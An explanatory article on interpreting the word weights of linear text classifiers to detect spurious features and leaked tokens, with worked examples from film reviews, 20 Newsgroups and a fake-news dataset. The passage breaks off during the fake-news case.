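# Reading the weights of linear text classifiers to find spurious features

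## Word-count classifiers, their weights and the Clever Hans problem

A linear text classifier gives each word in its vocabulary a number, called a weight, and sorts texts into categories by adding up the weights of their words. A positive weight counts towards a category, a negative weight counts against it, and the total determines the text's category. People use these classifiers to filter spam, identify the language of a text, attribute anonymous writing to an author and label reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

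The whole model is a list of words and numbers, so anyone can sort the list and look for words that shouldn't matter, such as a director's name in a classifier meant to judge whether a reviewer liked a film. Researchers call a word like this a spurious feature if it predicts the label in the data at hand, but not for a reason that should count. Exactly which reasons should count is disputed.

### From words to a score

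A classifier needs numbers as input, and the simplest way to get them from a text is the bag of words, which counts how often each vocabulary word occurs and ignores word order. *Feature extraction*, part of the documentation for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of "This is the first document." and "Is this the first document?" These sentences produce identical counts, so a classifier that uses only those counts can't distinguish the statement from the question. Counting pairs of neighbouring words as well as single ones recovers some of the order but makes the vocabulary much bigger. Even with single words, a collection of 10,000 emails has a vocabulary on the order of 100,000 words, while any one email uses between 100 and 1,000 of them, so almost all of its counts are zero. A word that never occurred in the training texts has no weight, so the classifier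 ignores it.

Many classifiers replace the raw count with a tf-idf score (term frequency times inverse document frequency), which is a word's count in a document multiplied by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. In scikit-learn's default version, the factor is ln((1 + n)/(1 + d)) + 1 for a word found in d of n documents. With six documents, a word found in all of them has a factor of 1, and a word found in only one has a factor of about 2.25. Scikit-learn then scales each document's vector of scores to the same length.

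Logistic regression is the standard method for turning counts into a decision. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, set it out in two steps. The first is a weighted sum, to which the classifier adds a constant, the intercept:

score = intercept + (weight of word 1 × count of word 1) + (weight of word 2 × count of word 2) + …

The score can be any number, positive or negative. The second step squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, so that it can serve as a probability:

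probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A hypothetical classifier for film reviews has an intercept of −0.2, a weight of +1.4 for "spielberg", a weight of −1.8 for "boring" and a weight of zero for every other word. A review that contains each of these two words once scores −0.2 + 1.4 − 1.8 = −0.6, which gives a probability of 0.35 that the review is positive. The classifier labels it negative because the probability is below one half.

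The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the score is the logarithm of those odds, or log-odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so each occurrence of "spielberg" multiplies the odds of a positive review by e^1.4, or about 4, and each "boring" divides them by about 6.

| Words in the review | Score | Odds of positive | Probability of positive |
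|---|---|---|---|
| neither word | −0.2 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| "boring" once | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.12 |
| "spielberg" once | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.77 |
| both words once | −0.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| "spielberg" twice, "boring" once | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.69 |

Adding the director's name always multiplies the odds of a positive label by 4, but the change in probability depends on the other words in the review. The name raises the probability from 0.45 to 0.77 in a review without "boring", but only from 0.12 to 0.35 in a review with "boring". The last row is troubling because a review that calls the film boring is classified as positive when it names the director twice.

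With more than two categories, the classifier has a separate weight for each pairing of word and category. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, an exclamation mark might have positive weights for favourable and unfavourable reviews and a strongly negative weight for neutral ones.

### Where the weights come from

Training sets the weights from texts that people have labelled. It starts with all weights at zero, takes the texts one at a time or in batches, and after each step shifts the weights a little in the direction that would have made the right label more probable. In logistic regression, training multiplies the classifier's error on the text (the predicted probability minus the true label, which is 1 or 0) by the word's count and a small constant, then subtracts the result from the word's weight. Suppose the invented review with both words is labelled "negative". The error is 0.35 and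 each word occurs once, so with a constant of 0.1 both weights fall by 0.035, from 1.4 to 1.365 for "spielberg" and from −1.8 to −1.835 for "boring". The rule treats names and opinion words the same way. If most training reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, the upward shifts will tend to outweigh the downward ones, and the name will end up with a positive weight whatever made those reviews favourable.

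A model with 100,000 weights can also fit its training texts too closely (overfitting). A word that occurs three times, by luck always in favourable reviews, can end up with a very large weight. Developers detect overfitting by measuring accuracy on a test set of labelled texts kept out of training, which is called held-out accuracy. They prevent it with regularisation, a penalty on large weights that training must balance against fitting the labels. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights and tends to leave many small ones. L1 regularisation penalises the sum of their absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of words. The developer chooses the strength of either penalty.

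Two other common models have weights that people read in the same way. The linear support vector machine computes the same kind of weighted sum, but its training penalises a text only if the score falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. scikit-learn's *Linear Models* describes the ridge classifier as recoding the two labels as −1 and +1, fitting the scores to those numbers by least squares with an L2 penalty, and predicting the label from the sign of the score. The three methods can reach similar accuracy. Scores from the support vector machine and the ridge classifier are not log-odds, so a weight of 1.4 in a ridge classifier does not mean a fourfold change in the odds. The signs of the weights and the ranking of the words can still be interpreted in the same way.

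### The horse that read its questioners

A horse named Hans is a famous example of reaching right answers in the wrong way. Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, exhibited him in a Berlin courtyard in the early 1900s. Hans tapped out answers with his hoof and got a piece of bread or carrot when he was right. He appeared to add, read German, tell the time and know the calendar. A commission of thirteen men examined the performances in September 1904 and found no trickery.

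*Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, first published in German in 1907, describes the experiments of October and November 1904 that settled the matter. Pfungst alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When shown cards with numbers on them, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the answer and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

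The cue was a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up slightly without knowing it, and he stopped.

An earlier round of tests had nearly led to the opposite conclusion. Von Osten had at first allowed only small blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials the experimenters could not be sure whether Hans had looked around the edge. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those uncertain trials. If Pfungst had counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, the horse would have seemed not to need visual signs.

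"Clever Hans effect" became the name for a correct answer reached through an unintended cue. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied the name to machine learning in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They took two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older way of summarising an image as a list of numbers. Both had excellent accuracy on the test photographs. The researchers then computed heatmaps showing which parts of a picture contributed most to a decision. In horse pictures, these were the horse and its rider for the network, but the lower left corner for the older classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a small tag in that corner naming their source.

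The researchers edited pictures to confirm that the tag mattered. Cutting it out of horse photographs considerably weakened the older classifier's decision but barely changed the network's. Pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The network also used an unintended cue, the mostly plain blue padding added to the borders of aeroplane pictures. The researchers missed this cue when they inspected heatmaps by hand, and found it only after a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity.

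### Shortcuts, leaks and the limits of a test score

Researchers seldom define the Clever Hans effect formally. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, treats it as equivalent to relying on a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Shortcuts differ from overfitted rules, which already fail on new examples of the same kind as the training data. A shortcut works on those examples and fails only when the examples change in some systematic way that the intended rule can still handle.

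Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures perfectly: go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. New pictures made in the same way also fit all three rules, so testing on them cannot show which rule the network follows. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects to other positions, the network did no better than guessing, which showed that it had gone by position. They concede that the choice of intended rule lies "in the eye of the beholder"; people happen to expect the network to go by shape.

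Data leakage is a related fault in which information about the label gets into the inputs through the way someone collected or divided the data, and will be missing or meaningless once the classifier is in use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar medical case. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It could identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. In text, a leaked token is likewise a word that reveals the label only because of how the texts were gathered.

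"Spielberg" is a milder case, because reviewers do mention directors and will continue to, but the name is still a poor reason to call a review favourable. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a bag-of-words logistic regression to 10,662 sentences from film reviews. "Spielberg" and "animated" got strongly positive weights, as did words such as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The surname of the martial-arts actor Steven Seagal got a negative weight, larger in absolute size than that of "failure".

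Relying on a spurious word need not lower the test score. Suppose that 1,000 reviews mention Spielberg and 800 of them are favourable. A random split might put 800 of the reviews in the training set and 200 in the test set, with about 80% favourable in each. A rule that calls every such review favourable is then right about 80% of the time on both sets. If he makes a bad film and only 300 of the next 1,000 reviews that mention him are favourable, the same rule is right 30% of the time. The held-out accuracy would not reveal this risk, because the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews and had the same association between Spielberg's name and praise. Removing the name from the vocabulary might even lower the test score. Wang and Culotta accordingly do not expect accuracy on a random sample to improve when spurious words are removed.

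The usual precautions do not help much either. A larger test set from the same source measures the same 80% more precisely. Cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, still draws every part from the same source. Regularisation does little against a cue that occurs in hundreds of texts, because it mainly holds down the weights of words with little evidence behind them. Developers also often choose the strength of the penalty by accuracy on set-aside data, which favours settings that let a predictive cue keep its weight.

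One way to address this is to change the test so that the cue no longer correlates with the label, as Pfungst did by using questioners who didn't know the answers and by putting blinders on Hans. But someone usually has to suspect the cue before they can design such a test, and these suspicions are unreliable. Before Pfungst, observers had attributed Hans's answers to von Osten's slouch hat, the movement of a hand in a pocket full of carrots, and radiation from the human brain.

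The other way is to look at what the decision depends on. This can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, like the tag on the horse photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues needed a separate heatmap for each picture to examine an image classifier, because the features that matter to a nonlinear model can differ from one example to the next. In a linear model, as they point out, each feature has the same importance for every example. A single list of words sorted by weight therefore covers all the documents, and it takes almost no effort to print.

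## How to build and read a weight table

Building a weight table takes a few lines of code. The program that turns texts into counts stores a list of the vocabulary, and the fitted classifier stores its weights in the same order, so the code only has to pair each word with its weight and sort the pairs by weight. Deciding which strings of characters count as words, and then interpreting the weights, is harder.

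Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, used fairly typical settings to audit a popular fake-news collection. The collection contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma removed duplicates and the agency's name, lowercased the text, and replaced all characters except letters and apostrophes with spaces. Verma also excluded stop words (common words such as "the" and "and") and built a vocabulary of up to 50,000 single words and word pairs, each found in at least five articles but at most 90% of all articles. A logistic regression on tf-idf scores reached an F1 score of 0.981. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a classifier catches most of the fake articles and flags few genuine ones.

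### Choosing the tokens

A token is a string with its own entry in the vocabulary. Every rule for making tokens merges some strings and drops others, and a cue without an entry can't appear in the weight table.

Lower-casing merges "US" with "us". By default, scikit-learn also splits text at punctuation and drops one-character tokens, so "I" and exclamation marks disappear. In a film review, "8/10" and "3/10" both become "10". An email address breaks into pieces, so a university's name can appear in the table even if nobody wrote about the university. "Don't" becomes "don", which a reader could mistake for a man's name.

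*Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) removed markings such as SECRET and NOFORN from a collection of government cables, then checked the highest-weighted words of both classes for any that remained and found only generic vocabulary. In raw cables, however, the label sometimes appears with its letters spaced out, as in "S E C R E T". Scikit-learn's default tokenizer drops single letters, so the table would look clean even if such a banner were still in the text. The researchers also looked for spaced-out banners in the documents themselves, which is the right way to catch them. Searching the whole table for the markings would also help, because a word can influence many decisions without ranking near the top.

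Stop-word lists vary widely. Nothman, Qin and Yurchak (2018), in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages*, compared 52 English lists, which ranged from 24 to 988 words. Together the lists contained 2,066 different words, two-thirds of which appeared in fewer than a tenth of the lists. Scikit-learn's list included "system" and "cry", and the library's maintainers didn't know how the list's compilers had chosen its words.

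A stop list can also delete the most telling word in the collection. In *Fightin' Words*, Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) compared how Democrats and Republicans spoke about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. A standard list would have removed "her", which they considered almost certainly political in that debate. For an audit, it's usually better to leave stop words in. When Verma left them in, the F1 score barely changed, from 0.981 to 0.983.

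Limits on document frequency work the same way. A minimum of five documents removes a name that occurs in four. A maximum can do more harm, because a word that almost perfectly identifies a large class occurs in many documents. "Reuters" occurred in 99% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones, so it appeared in about 47% of the collection. A maximum of 50%, as in scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, would have kept it. If genuine articles had made up 55% of the collection, the same setting would have removed the word that best predicted the label, without warning.

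These settings don't hide anything that the fitted classifier uses, since a word outside the vocabulary has no effect on the score. But an excluded cue is still in the data. A classifier with different tokens can pick it up, and words that often occur with it can act as proxies. Deleting words from the printed list after fitting is worse, because the classifier still uses them. Monroe and colleagues point to published work in which the word lists were trimmed before publication.

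Some programs save memory by hashing, which uses a formula to turn each word into a position number without storing the word. According to the scikit-learn documentation, nobody can recover the words from those positions, so nobody can build a table that matches weights to words.

### Reading both ends and opening the documents

For two classes, a single sorted list is enough, with evidence for one class at the top and evidence for the other at the bottom. In Verma's table, the strongest evidence that an article was fake included "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images", which reflect how websites publish pictures. The strongest evidence that it was genuine included "said", the names of weekdays and "factbox", which reflect how a news agency writes. Someone who read only the "fake" end could easily miss that the agency's house style remained after its name was removed.

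It's worth checking which end of the table belongs to which class. *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a tutorial for the popular explanation tool SHAP, says in one sentence that higher values make a review more likely to be negative, and in the next that the features in red raise the chance of a positive review. Red marks the higher values, so the two sentences contradict each other. A quick test is to look at the sign of the weight for a word with an obvious meaning, such as "masterpiece".

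The table can only make a word look suspicious. To find out why the word has its weight, the analyst has to check where it occurs in the documents, preferably several from each class. If it always appears in a header, a photo credit or a signature, it probably came from how someone gathered the texts. If it occurs in many different sentences by many different writers, it may well belong to the subject. scikit-learn's example with newsgroup posts prints the first post containing "caltech", where the word is part of an email address.

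Reading the documents can also show that a suspicious word is relevant. The stem "bankruptci" was among the most Democratic words in the abortion speeches, though it looks like noise. Monroe and colleagues explain that Charles Schumer, a Democratic senator, had proposed an amendment to stop people who protested at abortion clinics from using bankruptcy to avoid their fines. The word was therefore connected to the debate, although they still doubt that it belongs among the most important words.

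### The ranking depends on the unit

The largest weight need not belong to the most influential feature. *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot* (Rousseeuw, 2024) gives a formula that predicts a car's horsepower from its top speed, length and engine displacement. Length has the largest coefficient in magnitude, −13.13, against 2.466 for top speed and 0.063 for displacement. But the formula measures length in metres, and cars typically differ by only a fraction of a metre. Across the cars in the data, the length term has a standard deviation of about 6 horsepower, compared with 68 for top speed and 92 for displacement, the reverse of the order by coefficient size.

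Word counts cause the same trouble, even though they all seem to have the same unit, because some words are much more common than others. Suppose the invented film-review classifier also has a weight of +0.05 for "the", which occurs 12 times in an average review with a standard deviation of 5. Lowering the intercept from −0.2 to −0.8 offsets those 12 occurrences, so the earlier scores still hold for a review that contains "the" 12 times. "Boring" occurs in 3% of reviews and "spielberg" in 0.5%, and neither occurs more than once in any review. A word that occurs exactly once in a share p of the documents and never in the rest has a mean count of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

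| Word | Weight | Mean count | Standard deviation | Weight × mean | Weight × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boring" | −1.8 | 0.03 | 0.17 | −0.054 | −0.31 |
| "spielberg" | +1.4 | 0.005 | 0.07 | +0.007 | +0.10 |
| "the" | +0.05 | 12 | 5 | +0.6 | +0.25 |

Ranked by absolute weight, the words are "boring", "spielberg", "the". This ranking shows how far one more occurrence of each word moves the score. It is useful for finding cues that can flip a decision, even if few reviews contain them. But the ranking depends on the unit of counting. Counting "the" in hundreds would raise its weight to 5 and put it first, without changing any score.

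Multiplying each weight by the word's mean gives the average feature effect, which is what the word adds to the score of an average document. Ranking words by this effect puts "the" first by a wide margin. Scikit-learn's newsgroup example ranks words this way after removing stop words. The ranking keeps out odd words that appear in only a handful of documents, but a word can add a lot to every score without helping to tell documents apart. If every review contained "the" exactly 12 times, its average effect would still be 0.6, but it would add the same amount to every score, as the intercept does.

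The weight times the standard deviation measures how much the word makes scores differ between documents. By this measure, the order is "boring", "the", "spielberg". scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* recommends this scaling as a useful proxy for importance. In its example, a model of wages for 534 people, union membership appears to matter most by raw coefficient, but age, experience and education rank higher after scaling.

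Both products stay the same when a feature is counted in different units, which is a good reason to print them next to the weight. But neither can replace the weight for finding spurious features. "Spielberg" ranks last by both products because it affects so few reviews, yet it can decide the label of a review that contains it.

Tf-idf scores make weights harder to read. When each document's vector is scaled to the same length, a word's value depends on the rest of the document. In a document of four different words, each used once and equally common in the collection, every word has a value of 0.5. With 100 such words, each has a value of 0.1. The same word then moves the score five times as far in the short document as in the long one, so one more occurrence no longer has a fixed effect.

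### Contributions within one document

To explain why one particular review got its score, people usually compare it with the average review. Rousseeuw and SHAP both use the same formula for a linear model:

contribution = weight × (value in this document − mean value)

SHAP's version assumes that the features are independent of each other. In logistic regression, contributions are in log-odds.

In a review that contains "boring" once, "spielberg" once and "the" 12 times, "boring" contributes −1.8 × (1 − 0.03) = −1.746, "spielberg" contributes 1.4 × (1 − 0.005) = +1.393, and "the" contributes nothing because its count is exactly average. The sum is −0.353. Adding the average score over all reviews, −0.247, gives −0.6, the score of this review in the previous section.

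A word that isn't in the review also gets a contribution. A review without "boring" gets −1.8 × (0 − 0.03) = +0.054, a small bonus for having less of the word than the average review. This hardly matters for rare words, but it does for common ones. If a word occurs once in half of the documents, its presence and its absence move the score equally far in opposite directions. In the SHAP tutorial, which uses IMDB film reviews, the absence of "bad" is often about as important as the words that are present. Many reviews contain "bad", so a review without it is already a little better than average.

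Compared with an empty document, absent words contribute zero and 12 occurrences of "the" contribute 0.6. Comparing with an average document is equally correct, since the choice is a convention, but an explanation should include which comparison was used and, for an average, which documents went into it.

### More than two categories

With more than two categories, each category gets its own column of weights. In scikit-learn's ridge classifier, each column separates one category from all the others, so its weights depend on the other categories. A word that distinguishes space from religion may not help distinguish space from astronomy. The example lists the top five words for each of four newsgroup topics. Most have a positive effect in one column and negative effects in the rest, but "god" and "people" have positive effects for both atheism and religion.

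The usual multi-category version of logistic regression trains all the columns together. Adding the same number to a word's weight in every category leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between columns matter. Suppose "spielberg" has weights of +0.9 for favourable reviews, −0.5 for unfavourable and −0.4 for neutral. The favourable and unfavourable weights differ by 1.4, so the name multiplies the odds of favourable over unfavourable by about 4, but the +0.9 can't be converted to a change in odds by itself.

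The bottom of each column is also worth reading. A phrase that occurs in the texts of every category except one, perhaps because one source formats its pages differently, may not be near the top of any column. It can still be strong evidence against the category that lacks it, and it will then appear at the bottom of that category's column.

### Rare words and repeated fits

Words with little evidence behind them often get extreme scores. Monroe and colleagues measured partisanship by the log-odds ratio, the logarithm of one party's odds of using a word divided by the other party's. This ratio is computed directly from counts, not by fitting a classifier, but it illustrates the problem. A word that only one party used has an infinite ratio. Adding a small amount to every count made the ratios finite, but obscure words still ranked as the most partisan.

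The variance of the log-odds ratio is roughly 1/(count in one party) + 1/(count in the other). If the parties speak equally often, a word that one uses three times and the other once has a log-odds ratio of about 1.1, with a standard error of 1.15. A word with counts of 300 and 100 has the same ratio, but its standard error is 0.115. A list sorted by ratio would put the two words side by side, although the first difference could easily be due to chance and the second almost certainly isn't.

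Setting a minimum frequency doesn't solve this. Monroe and colleagues argue that the most extreme words will then be ones that barely pass the threshold. Dividing each ratio by its standard error works much better. With that ranking, the Republican list emphasised babies and children, and the Democratic list emphasised women and their right to choose.

Regularisation helps limit the weights of rare words in a fitted classifier. Without a penalty, the weight of a word that occurs in only one class can keep growing for as long as training continues. The strength of the penalty therefore partly determines whether rare or common words fill the top of the table. Tf-idf counteracts the penalty's effect on rare words by giving them larger values, so a smaller weight has the same effect and is penalised less.

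The simplest check is to refit the classifier on slightly different data and see which weights stay similar. One way is to leave out a different fifth of the documents each time. Another is to draw documents at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, and repeat this perhaps a hundred times. A word that occurs in three documents will be missing from about one in twenty of these random samples. For each word, the analyst can then report the range of its weight and how often the weight kept its sign. The analyst shouldn't interpret a weight that keeps changing sign.

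Scikit-learn's developers did this 25 times with the wage model. In some fits the weight for age was negative and the weight for experience positive, and in others it was the reverse, because age and experience rise together and a change in one weight can offset a change in the other. When the developers dropped age, the weight for experience varied much less. The sign for age also depended on the penalty. The original fit, with almost no regularisation, gave age a negative weight. With an L2 penalty chosen for accuracy, age and experience both had positive weights and the predictions were about as good, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either sign for age. An L1 penalty removed one of the two features, and the weights again varied a lot between fits.

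Duplicate documents can make a rare word look well supported. Before removing duplicates, Verma found that 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. A name from one article with six copies would meet a five-document minimum and turn up in nearly every resample. Removing duplicates first helps, and so does leaving out whole authors or websites at a time instead of single documents.

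A weight's stability across fits is evidence that it isn't an accident of sampling, but the feature can still be spurious. For example, a leaked token that appears in thousands of documents will have almost the same large weight in every fit.

### What the table accounts for

The complete weight table, together with the intercept and the rules for turning text into numbers, describes the fitted scoring function exactly, which few explanations of a machine learning model do. Anyone who has all three can recompute every score by hand.

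Verma deleted the words with the largest absolute weights from the vocabulary, along with every word pair that contained them. F1 fell from 0.981 to 0.960 without the top 100 words, and to 0.926 without the top 1,000. The twenty words that usually get printed were good examples of what the classifier had picked up, but thousands of others carried much the same information, so removing only "video" and "getty" would not have solved the problem in this collection.

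Even the complete table describes only one classifier, and many can be trained on the same data. Verma's vocabularies ranged from 5,000 to 175,406 entries, each with its own table, and the smallest scored slightly higher than the largest (0.984 against 0.980). A word with a weight of zero may still predict the label well by itself if other words already supply the same information.

There is even less reason to read the weights as facts about the world. Scikit-learn's documentation warns against reading the coefficient for education as the effect of schooling on wages, because ability may raise both. A weight of +1.4 for "spielberg" could likewise mean that reviewers like his films or that the collection happens to cover his best ones, and the classifier would compute the same scores in either case.

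## Leaked and uninformative words that weight tables have exposed

The best-documented leaked words come from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from Usenet, a discussion network that predates the web. UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes it as 1,000 articles from each of 20 groups, on subjects from atheism to motorcycles. The usual task is to predict which group a message appeared in from its text.

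One version of the collection was already an attempt to make this task fair. It splits the messages by date, with the earlier 60% for training and the later 40% for testing. According to its description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, it leaves out duplicates and five header fields that identify the group, such as "Newsgroups" and "Path". It keeps the other header fields, signatures, and passages quoted from earlier messages.

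### Recognising the members of a group

In scikit-learn's newsgroup example, a ridge classifier separates four of the groups. It trains on 2,034 posts, first with all this extra material and then after a program has deleted headers, signatures and quotations. These are the five words with the largest average feature effect for each group:

| Group | Original posts | Stripped posts |
|---|---|---|
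| Atheism | keith, god, atheists, people, caltech | don, people, say, religion, post |
| Computer graphics | graphics, university, thanks, does, image | graphics, file, thanks, image, does |
| Space | space, nasa, orbit, moon, access | space, like, nasa, orbit, launch |
| Religion (miscellaneous) | christian, com, god, morality, people | god, christian, jesus, christians, wrong |

Keith was a prolific member of the atheism group who wrote from an address at Caltech, the California Institute of Technology. The post that scikit-learn prints to explain the word "caltech" is another member's reply to Keith, and it opens with a line giving Keith's name and address. Each reply of this kind added "keith" and "caltech" to another document, so deleting only the senders' own details would have left both words in the replies.

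Some of the other words are harder to judge. "Access" could come from sentences about access to space or from someone's address, and the only way to tell is to read the posts.

Stripping the posts shrank the vocabulary from 7,831 words to 5,316 and removed the names from the top of the table. The atheism column now begins with "don" (from "don't") and ends with "post", probably because members discussed each other's posts. These words are uninformative about atheism, since people say "don't" and "your post" in arguments about anything. They aren't leaked in the way that "keith" is, because they don't identify a person or a computer. "Thanks" is similarly uninformative. It may well mark the graphics group because people went there for technical help, but a textbook on computer graphics would have little use for the word.

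The stripping program uses simple rules that are far from perfect, according to scikit-learn. It is off by default, so anyone who loads the collection without changing that setting also gets the headers, signatures and quotations.

### One header line against three words about Christianity

ELI5's *Debugging scikit-learn text classification pipeline*, a tutorial for a Python library that displays weight tables, has a clearer example of header words. It fits a logistic regression to plain word counts from groups on atheism, Christianity, graphics and medicine. The strongest word for medicine is "pitt" (+2.016), just ahead of "doctor" (+1.951). For atheism, "mathew" (+1.991) and "keith" (+1.925) rank above "atheism" itself (+1.834). For Christianity, "rutgers" (+1.193) ranks above "church" (+1.030). "Pitt" and "rutgers" presumably come from university addresses.

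"Host" (−1.243), "nntp" (−1.181) and "posting" (−0.894) are at the bottom of the Christianity column. All three come from one header field, "NNTP-Posting-Host", which the tokenizer splits at the hyphens. One such line lowers the Christianity score by 3.318, which divides the odds of that group against the other three by about 28. Mentioning "church", "christians" and "christ" once each adds only 2.950, which isn't enough to offset the header line. The field was evidently less common in the Christian group. The position of "Rutgers" at the top of the column suggests that many of that group's posts reached Usenet by a different route.

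A short table can also make a legitimate word look suspicious. "Msg", which has a weight of +1.522 for medicine, could well mean the food additive monosodium glutamate in a medical group, although it looks like an abbreviation of "message".

The tutorial's first classifier gave a test post about having kidney stones a 0.989 probability of coming from the medical group. After the tutorial deleted headers and signatures and retrained, the probability fell to 0.732, and the score for medicine fell from 3.945 to 0.031, which corresponds to almost even odds. Although the post contains the words "kidney stones", "medication" and "surgically", most of the original confidence had depended on other text. The retrained classifier still gave high weights to words like "do" and "my".

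Accuracy on the 1,502 test posts fell from 0.891 to 0.852 with the stripped text, then rose to 0.892 after a switch from counts to tf-idf. These accuracies alone give no reason to prefer the last classifier to the first. Even the last classifier was trained on posts that still contained quotations and the lines naming the people quoted.

### Why "edu" heads the naive Bayes lists

scikit-learn's guide to the collection, *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, looks for the same problem with a naive Bayes classifier. For each group, naive Bayes estimates each word's probability from its share of all the words in that group's training posts. To score a new post for a group, it multiplies the logarithm of each word's probability by the word's count or tf-idf score in the post, then adds the results to the logarithm of the group's share of the training posts. It assigns the post to the group with the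 highest total.

The guide lists the ten most probable words for each of the four groups in the ridge example. "Edu" and "com" are in all four lists, and "edu" comes first for atheism and second for both graphics and space. These rankings aren't evidence of a leak, because the choice between two groups depends on the difference between their totals. A word's part in that difference is its count times the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities in the two groups, so this log ratio is the word's weight in the usual sense.

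Ranking words by their probability within a class mainly finds common words. "The" and "of" would normally head all four of the guide's lists, so someone must have filtered them out. Suppose "edu" makes up 0.4% of the words in both the atheism and the graphics posts, while "atheists" makes up 0.1% in the atheism posts and 0.001% in the graphics posts. "Edu" ranks higher in a list like the guide's because it is four times as probable as "atheists" in an atheism post. But a word's weight in the choice between the two groups is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probabilities in them. The ratio for "edu" is 1, so its weight is zero and it has no effect on the choice. "Atheists" has a ratio of 100 and a weight of 4.6.

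Names that occur in only one list are better evidence. "Keith", "livesey" and "sgi" are in the atheism list, "henry" and "toronto" in the space list, and "kent" and "sandvik" in the religion list. Livesey is the member who replied to Keith from an sgi.com address in the post about "caltech".

The scores are even better evidence. With all the extra material left in, naive Bayes had an F-score of 0.88, averaged over the four groups. When the guide removed this material from only the test posts, the score fell to 0.773. Removing it from the training posts as well didn't improve the score, which was then 0.770. This may be because naive Bayes estimates each word's probability separately, so removing "keith" from the atheism posts barely changes the relative probabilities of the remaining words. Logistic regression sets all its weights together, so it can give more weight to words about the topic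 once the names are gone.

Splitting the data by date didn't prevent any of this, because the same people kept posting into the test period and their names still predicted the group.

### Testing a newsgroup classifier on web pages

All of these scores come from Usenet posts, so they don't measure how well a classifier would recognise atheism or Christianity in other writing. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) tested this by training a classifier to separate the atheism group from the Christian group, then collecting 819 web pages on each subject from a web directory and hand-made lists.

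"Why Should I Trust You?" explains the predictions of a support vector machine with a curved boundary, which has no table of word weights. The paper introduces LIME, a method that builds a small weight table for a single text. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted, records how the prediction changes, and fits a linear model with only a few words to the results. For one post, those words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

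Ribeiro and colleagues then found "Posting" in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts came from the atheism group. *LIME* (2016), a blog post about the method, adds that almost 20% of the test posts also contained the word, and only two of these were from the Christian group. If the two groups were equally large, 1,000 training posts would include about 218 atheist posts with "Posting" and about 498 Christian posts without it. A rule that labeled posts with the word as atheist and all others as Christian would therefore be right about 716 times out of 1,000.

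The blog post instead used a random forest of 500 trees, which classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly. The forest correctly labelled one post as atheist, but deleting "Host" and "NNTP" from that post lowered the predicted probability of atheism from 0.57 to about 0.31, which changed the label.

For comparison, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second support vector machine after removing by hand many of the words that wouldn't generalise:

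| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the web pages right, so the original classifier had learned very little that applied to them. Cleaning lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on the posts and raised it by 11.7 points on the pages. Anyone choosing by the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier, but most people who saw LIME's explanations for both picked the better one.

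The cleaned classifier still did almost 20 points worse on web pages than on posts. Some leaked words may have survived the cleaning, since Ribeiro and colleagues found that names of prolific posters remained influential even without headers. But web pages about religion also differ from Usenet arguments in vocabulary and length, so even a classifier with no leaked words would probably lose some accuracy. The experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributed to the gap.

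### A different publisher for each label

All the genuine articles in the fake-news collection that Verma audited came from Reuters, and most open with a city name followed by "(Reuters)". *FakeSwarm* (2023), which trained detectors on the same collection, found that articles opening this way were always genuine, and removed the source from the text.

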